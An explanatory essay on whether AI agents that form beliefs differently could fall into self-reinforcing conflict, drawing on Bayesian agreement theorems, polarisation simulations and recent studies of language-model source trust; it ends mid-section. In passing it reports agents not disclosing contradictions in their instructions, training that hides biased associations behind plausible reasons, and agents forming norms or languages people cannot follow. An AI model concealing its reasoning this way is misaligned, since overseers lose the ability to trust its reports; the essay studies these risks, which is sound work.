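# Would AI systems that form beliefs differently fall into lasting conflict with each other and with people?

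## What would count as an intractable conflict between AI systems?

An AI agent is a program that takes in messages, stores information and acts or replies on its own. Today it usually runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Agents differ in what they assume at the start, how they revise their beliefs and whom they trust. The question is whether these differences could lead to conflicts, among agents or between agents and people, that sustain themselves and resist settlement. Probability theory, psychology, the study of human conflict and recent experiments on language models are all relevant to this question.

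Two agents that advise hospitals on which medicines to stock might both put the probability that a drug is safe at 0.9. Both then read the same report, in which a health body claims that the drug is unsafe. One agent lowers its probability to 0.083 and the other only to 0.899, so they now give opposite advice. This case is adapted from an example by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, in which a man makes a sensational claim on television, and the numbers come from XYZ Homework's *Statistical Inference for Everyone*.

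Neither agent has miscalculated. Both assume that the body would certainly issue this report if the drug were unsafe. They differ over what it would do if the drug were safe: the trusting agent puts the chance of a false alarm at 0.01, the distrustful one at 0.99. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, multiplies the probability of each possibility by how strongly that possibility predicts the report, and then rescales:

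- Trusting agent: (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) = 0.083
- Distrustful agent: (0.99 × 0.9) / (0.99 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) = 0.899

Jaynes's explanation, quoted in the blog post *converging and diverging views* (2009), is that the evidence people received was "somebody claims that the drug is unsafe", not "the drug is unsafe", and how much weight they give a claim depends on their view of the person making it. He thought scientists converge quickly because they seldom catch a colleague in a false report. In politics, people expect distortion from every side, so the same news can leave them further apart.

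### The four parts of a belief-forming method

An agent's belief-forming method has four parts, and the drug case lets us vary each one separately. The *prior* is the probability an agent gives a claim before it sees the evidence in question. Both agents had the same prior, so it cannot explain their disagreement, which came from a difference in how much they trusted the source. XYZ Homework also includes an observer who starts at 0.1, mildly distrusts the source (a false-alarm chance of 0.3) and ends at 0.032. This observer's prior was far from the trusting agent's, but after a single report its belief was close to that agent's.

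The *revision rule* is the procedure that turns an old belief and new evidence into a new belief. All the observers above use Bayes' rule, but an agent could instead move halfway towards whatever it reads, lowering its belief from 0.9 to 0.45, or keep its belief unchanged until a second body confirms the finding.

An agent's *representation* of a question is the set of possibilities it considers and the links it draws among them. If the question is whether a drug is safe, one agent may take "safe" to mean that serious harm is rare, while another takes it to mean that the benefits outweigh the harms for the patients likely to take the drug. One agent may also consider the possibility of a contaminated batch, while another's representation doesn't include it.

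*Trust* is the weight an agent gives a source, which here depends on the agent's estimate of how often the source raises false alarms. Distrust can also make a report count as evidence against its own claim. Suppose the distrustful agent thought the body more likely to attack safe drugs than unsafe ones, with a 0.99 chance of this report if the drug is safe and 0.5 if it is not. The report would then *raise* the agent's confidence in the drug from 0.9 to about 0.95. A reader of the blog post objected that this should never happen, because even a dishonest opponent risks being exposed as a fraud and so is slightly more likely to make a claim when it is true. If the objection holds, reasonable distrust can lead a listener to ignore a source, but not to become more confident that its claim is false. The objection seems right for sources that suffer when they are caught, and less clearly right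 for other sources.

### Different verdicts and different pictures

The cognitive scientists Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of Disagreement*, distinguish two things that ordinary talk of disagreement runs together. *Divergence* is the distance between two evaluations of the same object. For the two drug agents it is the difference between 0.899 and 0.083, or 0.816. *Misalignment* is a difference in how the parties represent the object. Researchers usually estimate it by asking each party how similar various pairs of items are and comparing the two patterns of answers. (In AI safety the word more often means that a system's goals depart from its developer's; the sense here is narrower.)

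Either can occur without the other. Galileo and Pope Urban VIII held opposed pictures of the solar system, yet the early sun-centred and earth-centred models predicted much the same positions for the planets in the sky. Anyone who compared only the predictions would have concluded that the two men agreed. Oktar and colleagues also give an example of the opposite case, in which two people both believe that vaccines come out of scientific research but disagree about mandating them because one of them distrusts academic research, which nobody measured. They treat trust in a source as one component of a representation, but it is discussed separately here because the disagreement itself can change it.

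The distinction matters most when somebody tries to settle the dispute. The obvious remedy is to give both sides the same data, which works when one agent has simply not seen a trial that the other has read, but fails for the drug agents. If each further report were independent of the last, a hundred of them would lower the distrustful agent's probability only to about 0.77, whereas one was enough for the trusting agent. Evidence about the health body, such as a record of how its past warnings turned out, could change the distrustful agent's mind. Astronomers had the same difficulty. The stars look the same size all year, which fitted both a central earth and very distant stars, so each school counted it as support. Astronomers needed the cycles of Venus, on which the theories differed, to tell them apart.

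A remedy can also produce only surface agreement. Oktar and colleagues worry that this could happen with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model towards the outputs the raters prefer. The training makes the model diverge less from the raters, but it need not change the model's underlying associations and may make them harder to find. In one experiment that Oktar and colleagues cite, models that would denounce prejudice if asked still picked the stereotyped suspect in ambiguous crime stories, then gave irrelevant details as reasons.

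Some disagreements come down to neither data nor pictures. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) sorts groups of agents by whether their reasoning is similar and whether their conclusions agree, and treats similar reasoning with different conclusions as a likely sign that the agents weigh values differently. Two agents might accept the same estimate of a drug's risk and still differ over how much risk a patient should bear. (How similar is similar enough is a threshold that the designer has to set.)

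### Why language-model agents differ

A language model by itself only continues text. Software turns it into an agent by assembling a block of text, passing it to the model, and carrying out the actions in the model's reply, such as a web search, a payment, or a message to another agent. The block normally includes *instructions*, often called a prompt, which state the task and sometimes assign a *persona*, a character for the model to play. It also includes *memory*, notes that the software saved from earlier work. The model's internal settings usually stay fixed during use, so if an agent seems to have learned to distrust someone, its memory generally contains a note to that effect.

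Agents can differ because their developers choose different training texts and fine-tune the models differently (train them further on selected examples or ratings). They can also differ in the prompts and tools their deployers add, and in the memories they build up from experience. Two agents on the same model can disagree because their memories differ. A *heterogeneous population*, whose agents run on different models or use different belief-forming methods, has deeper sources of difference than a set of personas on a single model.

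Researchers can measure some of this. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) measures something like a prior by eliciting what a model answers from training alone, then supplies documents that contradict that answer. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested trust by showing twelve models from six providers pairs of items that differed only in their named source and asking which item was better. Several models strongly and consistently preferred certain sources. Two models fine-tuned differently from the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, had markedly different preferences, so fine-tuning alone can change which sources a model trusts. Instructions to ignore the source had little effect. The tested models were mostly small and are now well behind the frontier, though the larger ones among them showed stronger preferences.

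An agent's own materials can also contradict each other. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) covers 1,383 runs on three models in which a remembered fact or preference contradicted a stored procedure of equal standing. The agents followed the procedure anywhere from 28% to 97% of the time, and the order in which the two texts were loaded affected which one they followed. In 89% of runs, the agent did not disclose the contradiction. Two agents with identical models and files could therefore act differently because the files were loaded in a different order, without either agent reporting why.

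Developers cannot avoid choosing a policy on sources by telling an agent to judge arguments and ignore who makes them. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) points out that this is itself a substantive policy, because an argument for a carbon tax is different evidence when it comes from a conservative institute than when it comes from a group that everyone expects to favour the tax.

### From disagreement to intractable conflict

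Lasting disagreement, mutual distrust and conflict over actions are separate conditions, but people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. It helps to treat them as successive levels.

| Rung | What an observer would have to see | In the drug case |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Agents give different answers to the same question, and do so repeatedly, since a model's answers vary from run to run | One agent rates the drug safe, the other unsafe |
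| Belief polarisation | The gap between their beliefs grows over time, sometimes on the same evidence | The gap goes from 0 to 0.816 after one report |
| Distrust | An agent gives identical content less weight when it comes from the other agent | Each discounts a sound trial because the other supplied it |
| Conflict over action | Agents pursue incompatible actions, or claim the same resource, and work against each other | One orders the drug for a shared pharmacy and the other cancels the order |
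| Intractable conflict | The struggle continues through real attempts to end it by evidence, argument and bargaining | Orders and cancellations go on after an audit, a debate and an offer to split the budget |

Reaching one rung does not guarantee reaching the next. Disagreement can shrink, as it did for the observer who started at 0.1, or stay the same for generations, as it did among astronomers. Polarisation need not make the parties distrust each other. The drug agents moved apart over a third party's credibility, and neither has yet learned anything about the other. The rungs also do not always come in order. Among people, *affective polarisation*, which is dislike and distrust of the other side, can be strong even when the two sides' opinions are close. A *camp* is a set of agents that agree with and trust one another and distrust another such set. Even two camps have nothing to fight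 over if they advise separate hospitals with separate budgets, and agents who agree on every fact may still compete for the last box of a drug.

Research on human conflict offers tested terms for the top rung. In *Intractable Conflicts*, the sociologist Kriesberg (2010) names three features: the conflict lasts a long time, the parties or interested observers regard the way it is waged as destructive, and attempts to end it fail. Each is a matter of degree. A long conflict is not necessarily intractable. Kriesberg gives the examples of disputes between workers and managers and between left and right, which may never end but which many societies manage well. Crocker, Hampson and Aall describe a group of experts convened by the United States Institute of Peace. The group noticed that people often take "intractable" to mean "unresolvable" when it should mean "resistant to resolution", and some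 members feared that the word itself would discourage peacemakers.

An intractable conflict between AI agents is one over actions or resources that persists despite the evidence, argument and bargaining available to the parties. For large social conflicts, Kriesberg suggests a threshold of more than one generation, because by then the parties have probably learned and internalised reasons to go on fighting. A plausible counterpart for agents would exclude a thousand angry messages exchanged in an afternoon and require the conflict to outlast the agents that began it. The conflict would have to continue after memories are cleared or the model is changed, because successors pick up the hostility from shared records.

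A conflict is *self-reinforcing* when its effects, such as distrust, avoidance or selective learning, widen or preserve the division that caused them. Kriesberg lists several ways this happens among people. Leaders keep fighting so that past losses won't have been for nothing, and some individuals gain money or status from the fight. Contact between the sides breaks down, so each knows less about the other and may eventually see even a conciliatory gesture as a trick.

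### The worry and the doubt

Neither drug agent reasoned badly, so better reasoning alone would not bring them together, and further reports from the distrusted body would hardly help. Models already differ in what they trust. Fine-tuning can create such differences, and a plain instruction does little to remove them. When agents settle conflicts among their own sources without saying so, others also have to guess where a disagreement lies. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) adds that agents who work together may develop their own languages and norms for what counts as knowledge, which people might be unable to follow. If two such groups came to treat each other's testimony as worthless, neither would accept evidence from the other, and every failed exchange would seem to confirm their distrust. Agents in control of money or machines could then act on the division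 before any person understood it.

One reason to doubt that AI systems would fall into lasting conflict is that current models are so alike. Where Khan and colleagues found strong source preferences, the rankings correlated strongly across models, probably because developers train on much the same web text. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, and attributed the facts to invented sources. Eleven of the 13 preferred both governments and newspapers to both private individuals and social media users. Simply repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference, which makes such models easy to mislead but suggests that their preferences are shallow. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the test offered only two answers, although the ranking mostly held when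 models could decline to answer. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* itself lists homogenised knowledge among the risks, which is close to the opposite of lasting division. Agents also lack much of what sustains human conflicts, such as deaths to avenge or careers that depend on the fight, unless a designer or a memory file supplies some equivalent. An owner who wants the conflict to stop can edit the file or replace the model.

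## Should agents who see the same evidence come to agree?

The two drug agents read the same report and made no mistake, but their beliefs diverged. Several theorems in probability theory seem to make such divergence impossible or at least temporary, because they show that agents who follow Bayes' rule will end up with the same beliefs if certain premises hold. How far the theorems apply to AI systems depends on how often those premises hold.

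### Why Bayesian agents cannot agree to disagree

In the best-known result, from game theory, Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two agents with the same prior must have equal estimates of an event if their current estimates are common knowledge. This holds even if the agents have seen quite different evidence and neither reveals it.

A fact is *common knowledge* between two agents when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. A public announcement that both agents hear and believe normally makes a fact common knowledge.

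In symbols, let p be the shared prior over all possible states of the world, and let E be the event in question. Agent A's evidence leaves open a set of states X, and agent B's leaves open a set Y. Their estimates are:

- a = p(E ∩ X) / p(X)
- b = p(E ∩ Y) / p(Y)

The theorem is that if A and B share a prior p, and their estimates a and b of the probability of E are common knowledge, then a = b. To prove this, let C be the smallest set of states that A and B commonly know to contain the truth. C divides into non-overlapping pieces, one for each body of evidence A might have had. Since A's estimate is common knowledge, A would have reached the same number a in every piece, so p(E ∩ piece) = a × p(piece). Adding up the pieces gives p(E ∩ C) = a × p(C). The same argument for B gives p(E ∩ C) = b × p(C), so a = b.

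Two agents can know each other's estimates and still disagree, as a small example from Aumann shows. There are four equally likely states, w, x, y and z. Event E is true in w and z, and the actual state is w. A can tell only whether the state is in the pair {w, x} or the pair {y, z}. B can tell only whether it is z. So A's estimate of the probability of E is 1/2, and B's is 1/3. A knows B's estimate, because B would say 1/3 in both w and x. B knows A's, because A would say 1/2 in any state. But B doesn't know that A knows B's estimate, because B thinks the state could be y, and in y, A couldn't tell whether B's estimate was 1/3 or 1.

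### Reaching agreement by exchanging estimates

Suppose B says "1/3" aloud. A already knew the number, but the announcement makes it public that the state isn't z. A replies "1/2". If the state had been y, ruling out z would have left A with only y, and A would have said 0. B can therefore rule out y and move to 1/2. The agents now agree, though neither has described its evidence.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that this procedure always ends in agreement if the agents share a prior and each has only finitely many possible bodies of evidence. When A announces a, B drops every state in which A would have announced something else:

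- new Y = Y ∩ {states in which A's estimate would be a}

A then uses B's reply to rule out states in the same way. The number of states is finite, so eventually the announcements rule out no more of them. The estimates are then common knowledge, and by the agreement theorem they are equal.

To an onlooker, two agents exchanging estimates can seem deadlocked until they agree. For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis could construct a case in which both agents repeat the same conflicting estimates for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n. Each repetition still lets the agents rule out some possibilities.

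Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* refutes the conjecture he started from, that honest agents disagree simply because they run out of time. Two agents can come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is on the order of a thousand messages, which is a long conversation for people but not for programs. The bound doesn't grow with the amount the agents know, and it holds even if each message is a two-bit summary. For N agents on a network where messages can get from anyone to anyone in at most d steps, on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages are enough.

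Computation is a harder limit. Aaronson also gave a procedure by which agents with limited computing power could imitate perfect Bayesians in such a conversation. Its running time doesn't depend on how much they know either, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion at the tolerances above. Aaronson conceded that the procedure was not practical. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) improves on this with protocols that run in polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem) and make no assumptions about how the data are distributed. The older results follow as a special case when the agents are Bayesians with a known common prior. So agents can reach agreement without being ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power.

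Ordinary argument is far from what the theory describes. Suppose B has put the chance of some event at 5%, and A is about to announce 90%. In Aaronson's setting, A should expect B to move to 90%, on average, because A's estimate already takes into account everything A knows, including B's 5%. In an ordinary argument, A might expect B to go up only to 15%, as a polite concession.

### Merging of opinions

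All of this assumes that the agents begin with a common prior. People often defend this assumption by arguing that shared experience will give agents nearly the same prior. This defence relies on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. The theorem allows different priors but requires the agents to see the same stream of data.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, sets it out as follows. Let P and Q be two agents' probabilities for the whole sequence of observations, past and future. After n observations, let d(n) be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event:

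- d(n) = max over events E of | P(E | first n observations) − Q(E | first n observations) |

If everything that has probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q, then d(n) goes to 0 as n grows, with probability 1 according to Q. For both agents to expect this, neither can rule out anything that the other considers possible.

The lecture illustrates merging with two agents who watch the same coin, one expecting heads about 11% of the time and the other about 89%. The coin lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are only about 0.01 apart, but d(n), which covers every event in the infinite future, has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. If instead one agent were certain that the rate was 30% and the other certain that it was 70%, no number of tosses would make them agree. A software designer can make even one agent certain by fixing a value.

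Even when agents' beliefs are guaranteed to merge, they can merge slowly. About 500 independent warnings would be needed to lower the distrustful drug agent's probability to 0.06, and few drugs receive that many before someone has to decide whether to stock them.

### What happens when the priors differ

The drug agents shared a prior only for the claim that the drug was safe. The agreement theorem requires much more, a common prior over every state of the world, including which reports a health body would issue in each state. Agents who disagree about the rate of false alarms therefore don't have a common prior in this sense. Without one, the proof fails at its last step, because each agent's estimate satisfies an equation in that agent's own prior, and the two estimates can differ.

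Take two agents who both put the chance that a drug is safe at 0.5. They then read that its manufacturer has submitted it to an outside reviewer. A thinks this report has probability 0.8 if the drug is safe and 0.2 if it isn't. B puts the two probabilities at 0.3 and 0.6. Bayes' rule gives:

- A: (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.80
- B: (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.33

Whether an agent becomes more or less confident depends only on the ratio of its two likelihoods. A's ratio is 4, so A becomes more confident, while B's is 0.5, so B becomes less confident. Telling each other the results doesn't help. If B knows what A assumes, B could already have worked out A's 0.80, so hearing it gives B no reason to change its own probability.

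*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that two people can read the same report and reasonably change their beliefs in opposite directions. It considers people who agree on how everything in a situation is connected and on how likely each outcome is given its causes, and who differ only in their background expectations. Their beliefs must move in the same direction if the evidence depends only on the hypothesis, but can move in opposite directions if the evidence also depends on another factor.

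The reviewer's standards could be that factor. Suppose A and B both accept these probabilities that a manufacturer would submit its drug:

| | Drug is safe | Drug is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer is strict | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Reviewer is lenient | 0.10 | 0.76 |

The manufacturer of a safe drug gains from a strict reviewer's approval and hardly needs a lenient one's, whereas the manufacturer of an unsafe drug wants a lenient reviewer to approve it. If A assigns probability 7/8 to the reviewer being strict, and B assigns 1/4, averaging over the rows with these weights gives exactly the likelihoods above. A and B disagree about the drug because they disagree about the reviewer. If both learned that the reviewer was strict, both would assign probability 0.88 to the drug being safe.

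Jern and colleagues used the same idea to reinterpret a 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Each side came away more convinced. The usual explanation is biased reading, but sound reasoning could produce the same result if readers think that researchers tend to find what they expect and that most researchers disagree with the reader's own view. Such readers would expect biased researchers to produce studies against their view whatever the truth, so they would give more weight to a study that supported their view in spite of the bias. This doesn't show that both sides did reason soundly. In a new experiment, though, Jern and colleagues found that people tended to update in the directions the theory predicts.

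Different background assumptions can justify only some polarisation. As *Rational Polarization* points out, a standard Bayesian's current belief must equal its own average forecast of its future belief. In the example, had the manufacturer not submitted the drug, A would have fallen to 0.20 and B would have risen to 0.64, so neither could say beforehand which way the news would push them. An agent that can predict that its reading will strengthen its present view is therefore breaking the standard rules, whatever it assumes about the sources. We can test AI agents for this by checking whether they grow more confident whichever way the evidence falls. If they do, background assumptions can't be the whole explanation.

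Economists and philosophers disagree about whether rational agents can have different priors. According to Aumann, the economist John Harsanyi held that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann thought his theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly. He didn't find the evidence conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

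### When unlimited data leave two learners apart

The merging theorem is about forecasts of future observations, so it does not guarantee that experience will remove the agents' other differences. The agents usually care about something they must infer from the observations, such as whether the drug is safe. Two agents can agree perfectly on what they will see next and still disagree about what it implies for the drug's safety.

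The standard argument that agents will come to agree assumes that they know how the evidence relates to the truth. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) showed what can happen when they are very slightly unsure of this. For every model in which agents come to agree, there is a version with vanishingly little uncertainty added in which they almost certainly end up disagreeing substantially.

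Their two-state example can be illustrated with a laboratory test that a batch of the drug either passes or fails. A starts with a probability of 1/3 that the drug is safe, and B starts with 2/3. A is almost sure that safe drugs pass 70% of the time and unsafe ones 30%, while B is almost sure that the figures are 72% and 28%. Each allows half a percentage point either way on these figures. Each also assigns a probability of 0.001 to the test being uninformative, in which case any pass rate could occur whether or not the drug is safe.

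Suppose that 70 of the first 100 batches pass. That is too few results to tell a rate of 70% from one of 72%, and both agents become nearly certain that the drug is safe. Now suppose the rate is still 70% after 50,000 batches. A expects exactly this rate from a safe drug and stays nearly certain. For B, the rate now clearly fits neither a safe drug nor an unsafe one, so B concludes that the test was uninformative and returns to a probability of 2/3 that the drug is safe. The gap between them is about 1/3, and more data will not reduce it.

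If the rate had settled at 72%, B would have become certain and A would have gone back to 1/3. At most other rates, neither would have learned anything. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that with these starting points, the long-run gap between the agents' beliefs is at least about 1/3 whatever the rate is. They can also foresee this gap, since each agent is almost sure that it will learn the truth and the other won't.

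B's return to 2/3 may look strange, because for a long time every pass counted in favour of the drug. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this kind of reversal with the example of a university president who has heard that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. A candidate with three papers in it would impress her, but one with 2,000 would make her start to doubt what she had heard about the journal. An agent built on the usual models of learning could not develop such doubts, and would go on trusting its model however badly it fitted the data.

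Some small doubts destroy agreement and others leave it intact, so how much of this applies in practice depends on details that are hard to observe. In one family of cases, Acemoglu and colleagues found that agreement is fragile when the probability an agent assigns to a rate falls slowly as that rate gets further from the one it expects, and survives when the probability falls quickly, as in a normal distribution. In the example, the agents agree after a hundred results and disagree after 50,000, so agreement among AI agents in a short trial is weak evidence that they will agree over a long deployment.

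### How far language-model agents meet the premises

The theorems describe agents who share a prior, follow Bayes' rule and can make their estimates common knowledge.

AI agents may be better placed than people to reconcile different priors. Aaronson considers what it would mean to trace two people's different priors back to their causes. Before those causes took effect, the two had the same prior, and everything since then counts as information they received. This eventually raises the questions of whether differences in priors could be written into DNA, and why anybody should favour an opinion that different genes would have reversed. For language models, the tracing ends at a definite point, because two agents on the same model began with identical settings and differ only in their prompts and memories. In principle, each could treat its prompt as one more piece of information and discount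 it accordingly. The two variants of Llama-3.1-8B that came to prefer different sources also began as one model. But an agent would have to know this history and reason from it, and the way developers normally build agents doesn't make them do so.

Models are weaker at updating their beliefs. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested how models revise their confidence as evidence comes in. According to *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026), it found that these revisions violate Bayesian norms and that the models' confidence is badly calibrated when the evidence conflicts. (A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives an answer 80% confidence.) The 2025 study predates the current generation of models, so its results may not hold for them. Akbar and colleagues had four newer models,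 including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge how strongly a remark supported one side of a question. The models tended to be overconfident, with an average calibration error of between 0.04 and 0.10 before correction, though the test set had only 20 remarks, all labelled by one person.

A Bayesian who receives the same two documents also reaches the same belief whichever comes first. The agents that acted differently depending on the order in which their files were loaded failed this requirement in their behavior, though perhaps not in their beliefs.

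Akbar and colleagues responded to these weaknesses by moving belief updating out of the language model. Each agent's belief is a number stored outside the model. The model turns this number into a remark, a second call to the model scores how far the remark supports one side, and a formula adjusts each listener's number. They ran populations of 20 agents on an invented policy question, with stubborn agents at both extremes and pliable ones in between. When the formula kept all past evidence at full weight, as exact Bayesian updating requires, the agents ended up close to consensus. When it gave older evidence less weight and pulled beliefs back towards their starting points, the disagreement lasted. With GPT-5.4 mini, the variance of the final beliefs was about 0.0001 in the first case and 0.053 in the second.

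The agents in the first condition reach consensus partly because the formula counts every remark as new evidence, even when the same agent has made it ten times. A Bayesian who knew where the remarks came from wouldn't count the repeats as new evidence. The forgetting condition may be closer to real deployments, where many agents have fixed instructions that stay in every prompt while older messages drop out of memory. Such an agent could be pulled back to its starting point in much the same way.

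The need for common knowledge raises a different difficulty. Programs can easily post their estimates where everyone can read them, but Aumann notes that announcing estimates makes them common knowledge only if the parties trust each other. Each must also believe that the other's estimate is a sound summary of the evidence. If models are known to update badly, a model that learns another's estimate has good reason to suspect an error and give the estimate much less weight. Agents that trust a source less the more it disagrees with them would violate this condition when they disagree, which is when it is needed.

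### Agreement, accuracy and what a transcript can show

If the premises did hold, the agents would agree, but they might not be right. Suppose two agents each privately see the toss of a different fair coin, and let E be the event that the coins match. Both give E a probability of 1/2, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other, although comparing coins would have told them whether E occurred. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare because, with probability 1, exchanging estimates takes the agents straight to the belief they would have formed by pooling their evidence. That result holds only if they share a prior, and if that prior is wrong, the pooled belief can be wrong too. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when an agreed estimate will be approximately correct.

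Communicating in language also introduces errors. In another condition, Akbar and colleagues made all 20 agents pliable, with an average starting belief of 0.50. The agents reached consensus on every model, but the belief they settled on varied widely, from 0.50 with GPT-5.4 and 0.44 with GPT-5.4 mini to 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. Each model slightly distorted the opinions it read or put into words, and these distortions accumulated where they all ran in the same direction. Two populations running on different models could therefore each agree internally but be far apart from each other, even if they had the same evidence.

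An observer who sees only the agents' messages would find it hard to tell which disagreements will last. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved that any finite exchange of estimates could be the start of a conversation between two perfect Bayesians with a common prior, unless one side claims complete certainty and the other doesn't immediately accept it. In one of their examples, one agent says 3/4 three times, and the other answers 1/4 twice before switching to 3/4. Two agents who have contradicted each other for a week may therefore still agree the next day. To predict whether they will, an observer has to examine what they assume about their sources and how they revise their beliefs. The agents may have to act while they still disagree, and two agents with different priors can each expect to win a dispute and so reject a bargain that an outsider would think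 fair.

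## How can distrust make a disagreement feed on itself?

The two drug agents each kept a fixed level of trust in the health body they disagreed about, even as reports came in. Real agents usually revise their trust, and they also judge one another. Suppose each drug agent treats any answer it thinks is wrong as a sign of a poor source. The agent that considers the drug unsafe hears the other call it safe, and trusts the other less. When the other agent later passes on a sound trial, the first agent gives it little weight. The disagreement therefore persists, which lowers trust further.

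Each step in this loop is defensible. An agent with some confidence in its own judgement has reason to doubt those who reach the opposite conclusion, and giving every source equal weight would be careless. Simulations of many agents reasoning this way show how strong the distrust must be to divide them into permanent camps.

### Two treatments and shared results

In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), the philosophers of science O'Connor and Weatherall simulated a community whose members all want the truth and share honest data. We can think of the members as doctors choosing between two treatments. The old one is known to work half the time. The new one works slightly more often, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random belief, a probability between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better. In every round, the doctors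 above 0.5 give the new treatment to a fixed number of patients. The others use the old treatment and learn nothing new from it. Everyone then sees all the results.

If all agents apply Bayes' rule and treat all results alike, the community reaches consensus. It usually settles on the truth, but sometimes an unlucky run of early results makes everyone abandon the new treatment, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

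O'Connor and Weatherall then added distrust. Let d be the distance between the listener's belief and the belief of the agent who ran the test, and let m measure how fast distrust grows with distance. When another agent reports a result E, the listener's confidence that E really occurred is:

- confidence in E = 1 − m × d × (1 − prior probability of E)

The listener works out what it would believe if E had occurred and what it would believe if E had not, then averages the two, using this confidence as the weight. (This is Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence.) The algebra simplifies to:

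- new belief = old belief + (1 − m × d) × (belief if it fully trusted the report − old belief)

A listener who agrees exactly with the tester updates fully on the report, and a listener at distance 1/m doesn't update at all. O'Connor and Weatherall tried two versions of the rule for listeners beyond that distance. In one, the listener ignores the report. In the other, which they call *anti-updating*, the factor (1 − m × d) becomes negative, so the listener moves away from what the report supports, at most as far as it would if it treated the report as certainly false.

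In their example, two agents start with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.3 that a new treatment is better than the old one, and the figures fit m = 2. The new treatment cures 60% of patients if it is better and 40% if it is worse. The first agent tries it on ten patients and cures seven, which raises its belief to 0.88. With full trust, the second agent's belief would have risen to 0.68, but at a distance of 0.3 it moves only 40% of the way, to 0.45. Both agents have moved towards the truth, yet the gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so the second agent will move only 14% of the way on the next result. If the first agent reaches 0.99 while the second is still below 0.49, the second stops learning from the first. It also runs no tests of its own, because it still thinks the old treatment is better.

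### When stable camps form

Beliefs can never be more than 1 apart, so agents can stop influencing each other only if m is greater than 1. At m = 1.1, an agent at 0.04 ignores an agent at 0.99, and a split can last. At m = 1, no split is permanent, but consensus took two to three times as long on average as it did without distrust. O'Connor and Weatherall got similar results with other formulas, as long as influence stopped at some distance. When influence became tiny but never stopped, the camps could last so long that they were practically permanent.

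They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with 2 to 20 agents and m between 0 and 3. In the version where agents ignore distant sources, 50% of runs ended in a stable split, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the falsehood. These percentages depend heavily on the settings they chose, as they acknowledge, and they counted a run as split even if only one agent held out. The effect of m is more informative. As m rose, splits became more common and more agents ended up on the wrong side. Splits were rarer when the new treatment was much better, but with enough distrust they still formed in almost every run.

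Anti-updating made splits slightly more common and usually made beliefs worse. Agents who only ignore the other side keep the doubtful belief they had when they stopped listening, though moderates can still persuade some of them. With anti-updating, every good result from a convinced agent lowers the doubters' belief further, until one camp's beliefs are above 0.99 and the other's are below 0.01. Some doubters whom moderates would have persuaded remain unpersuaded, because their reaction against the most convinced agents outweighs the good evidence they accept from the moderates.

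O'Connor and Weatherall had in mind a real dispute among physicians over whether Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks, can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Each side has access to the other's evidence but discounts it. Many mainstream physicians regard those who treat "chronic Lyme" as quacks, and are themselves suspected of serving insurers. In the model, such a split can arise without bad faith, biased reading or unequal access to data, though the Lyme dispute itself may have arisen differently.

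The model also understates the value of distrust, because every agent in it is honest and competent. When some sources mislead on purpose, as the tobacco industry's research committee did from 1954, a community that can't discount them does worse. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest a less dangerous test, which is to doubt a source when its data keep differing statistically from most other sources' data, whatever the source believes. For communities that have already split, they suggest asking a neutral group to review the evidence, since its beliefs would be closer to each camp's than the camps' beliefs are to each other. In the model, this works only if the neutral group's beliefs are within 1/m of the doubters' beliefs.

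### How distrust ties unrelated questions together

People who disagree about one subject often disagree about unrelated ones too. The usual explanation is a shared cause, such as an ideology. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) showed that distrust alone can produce this pattern.

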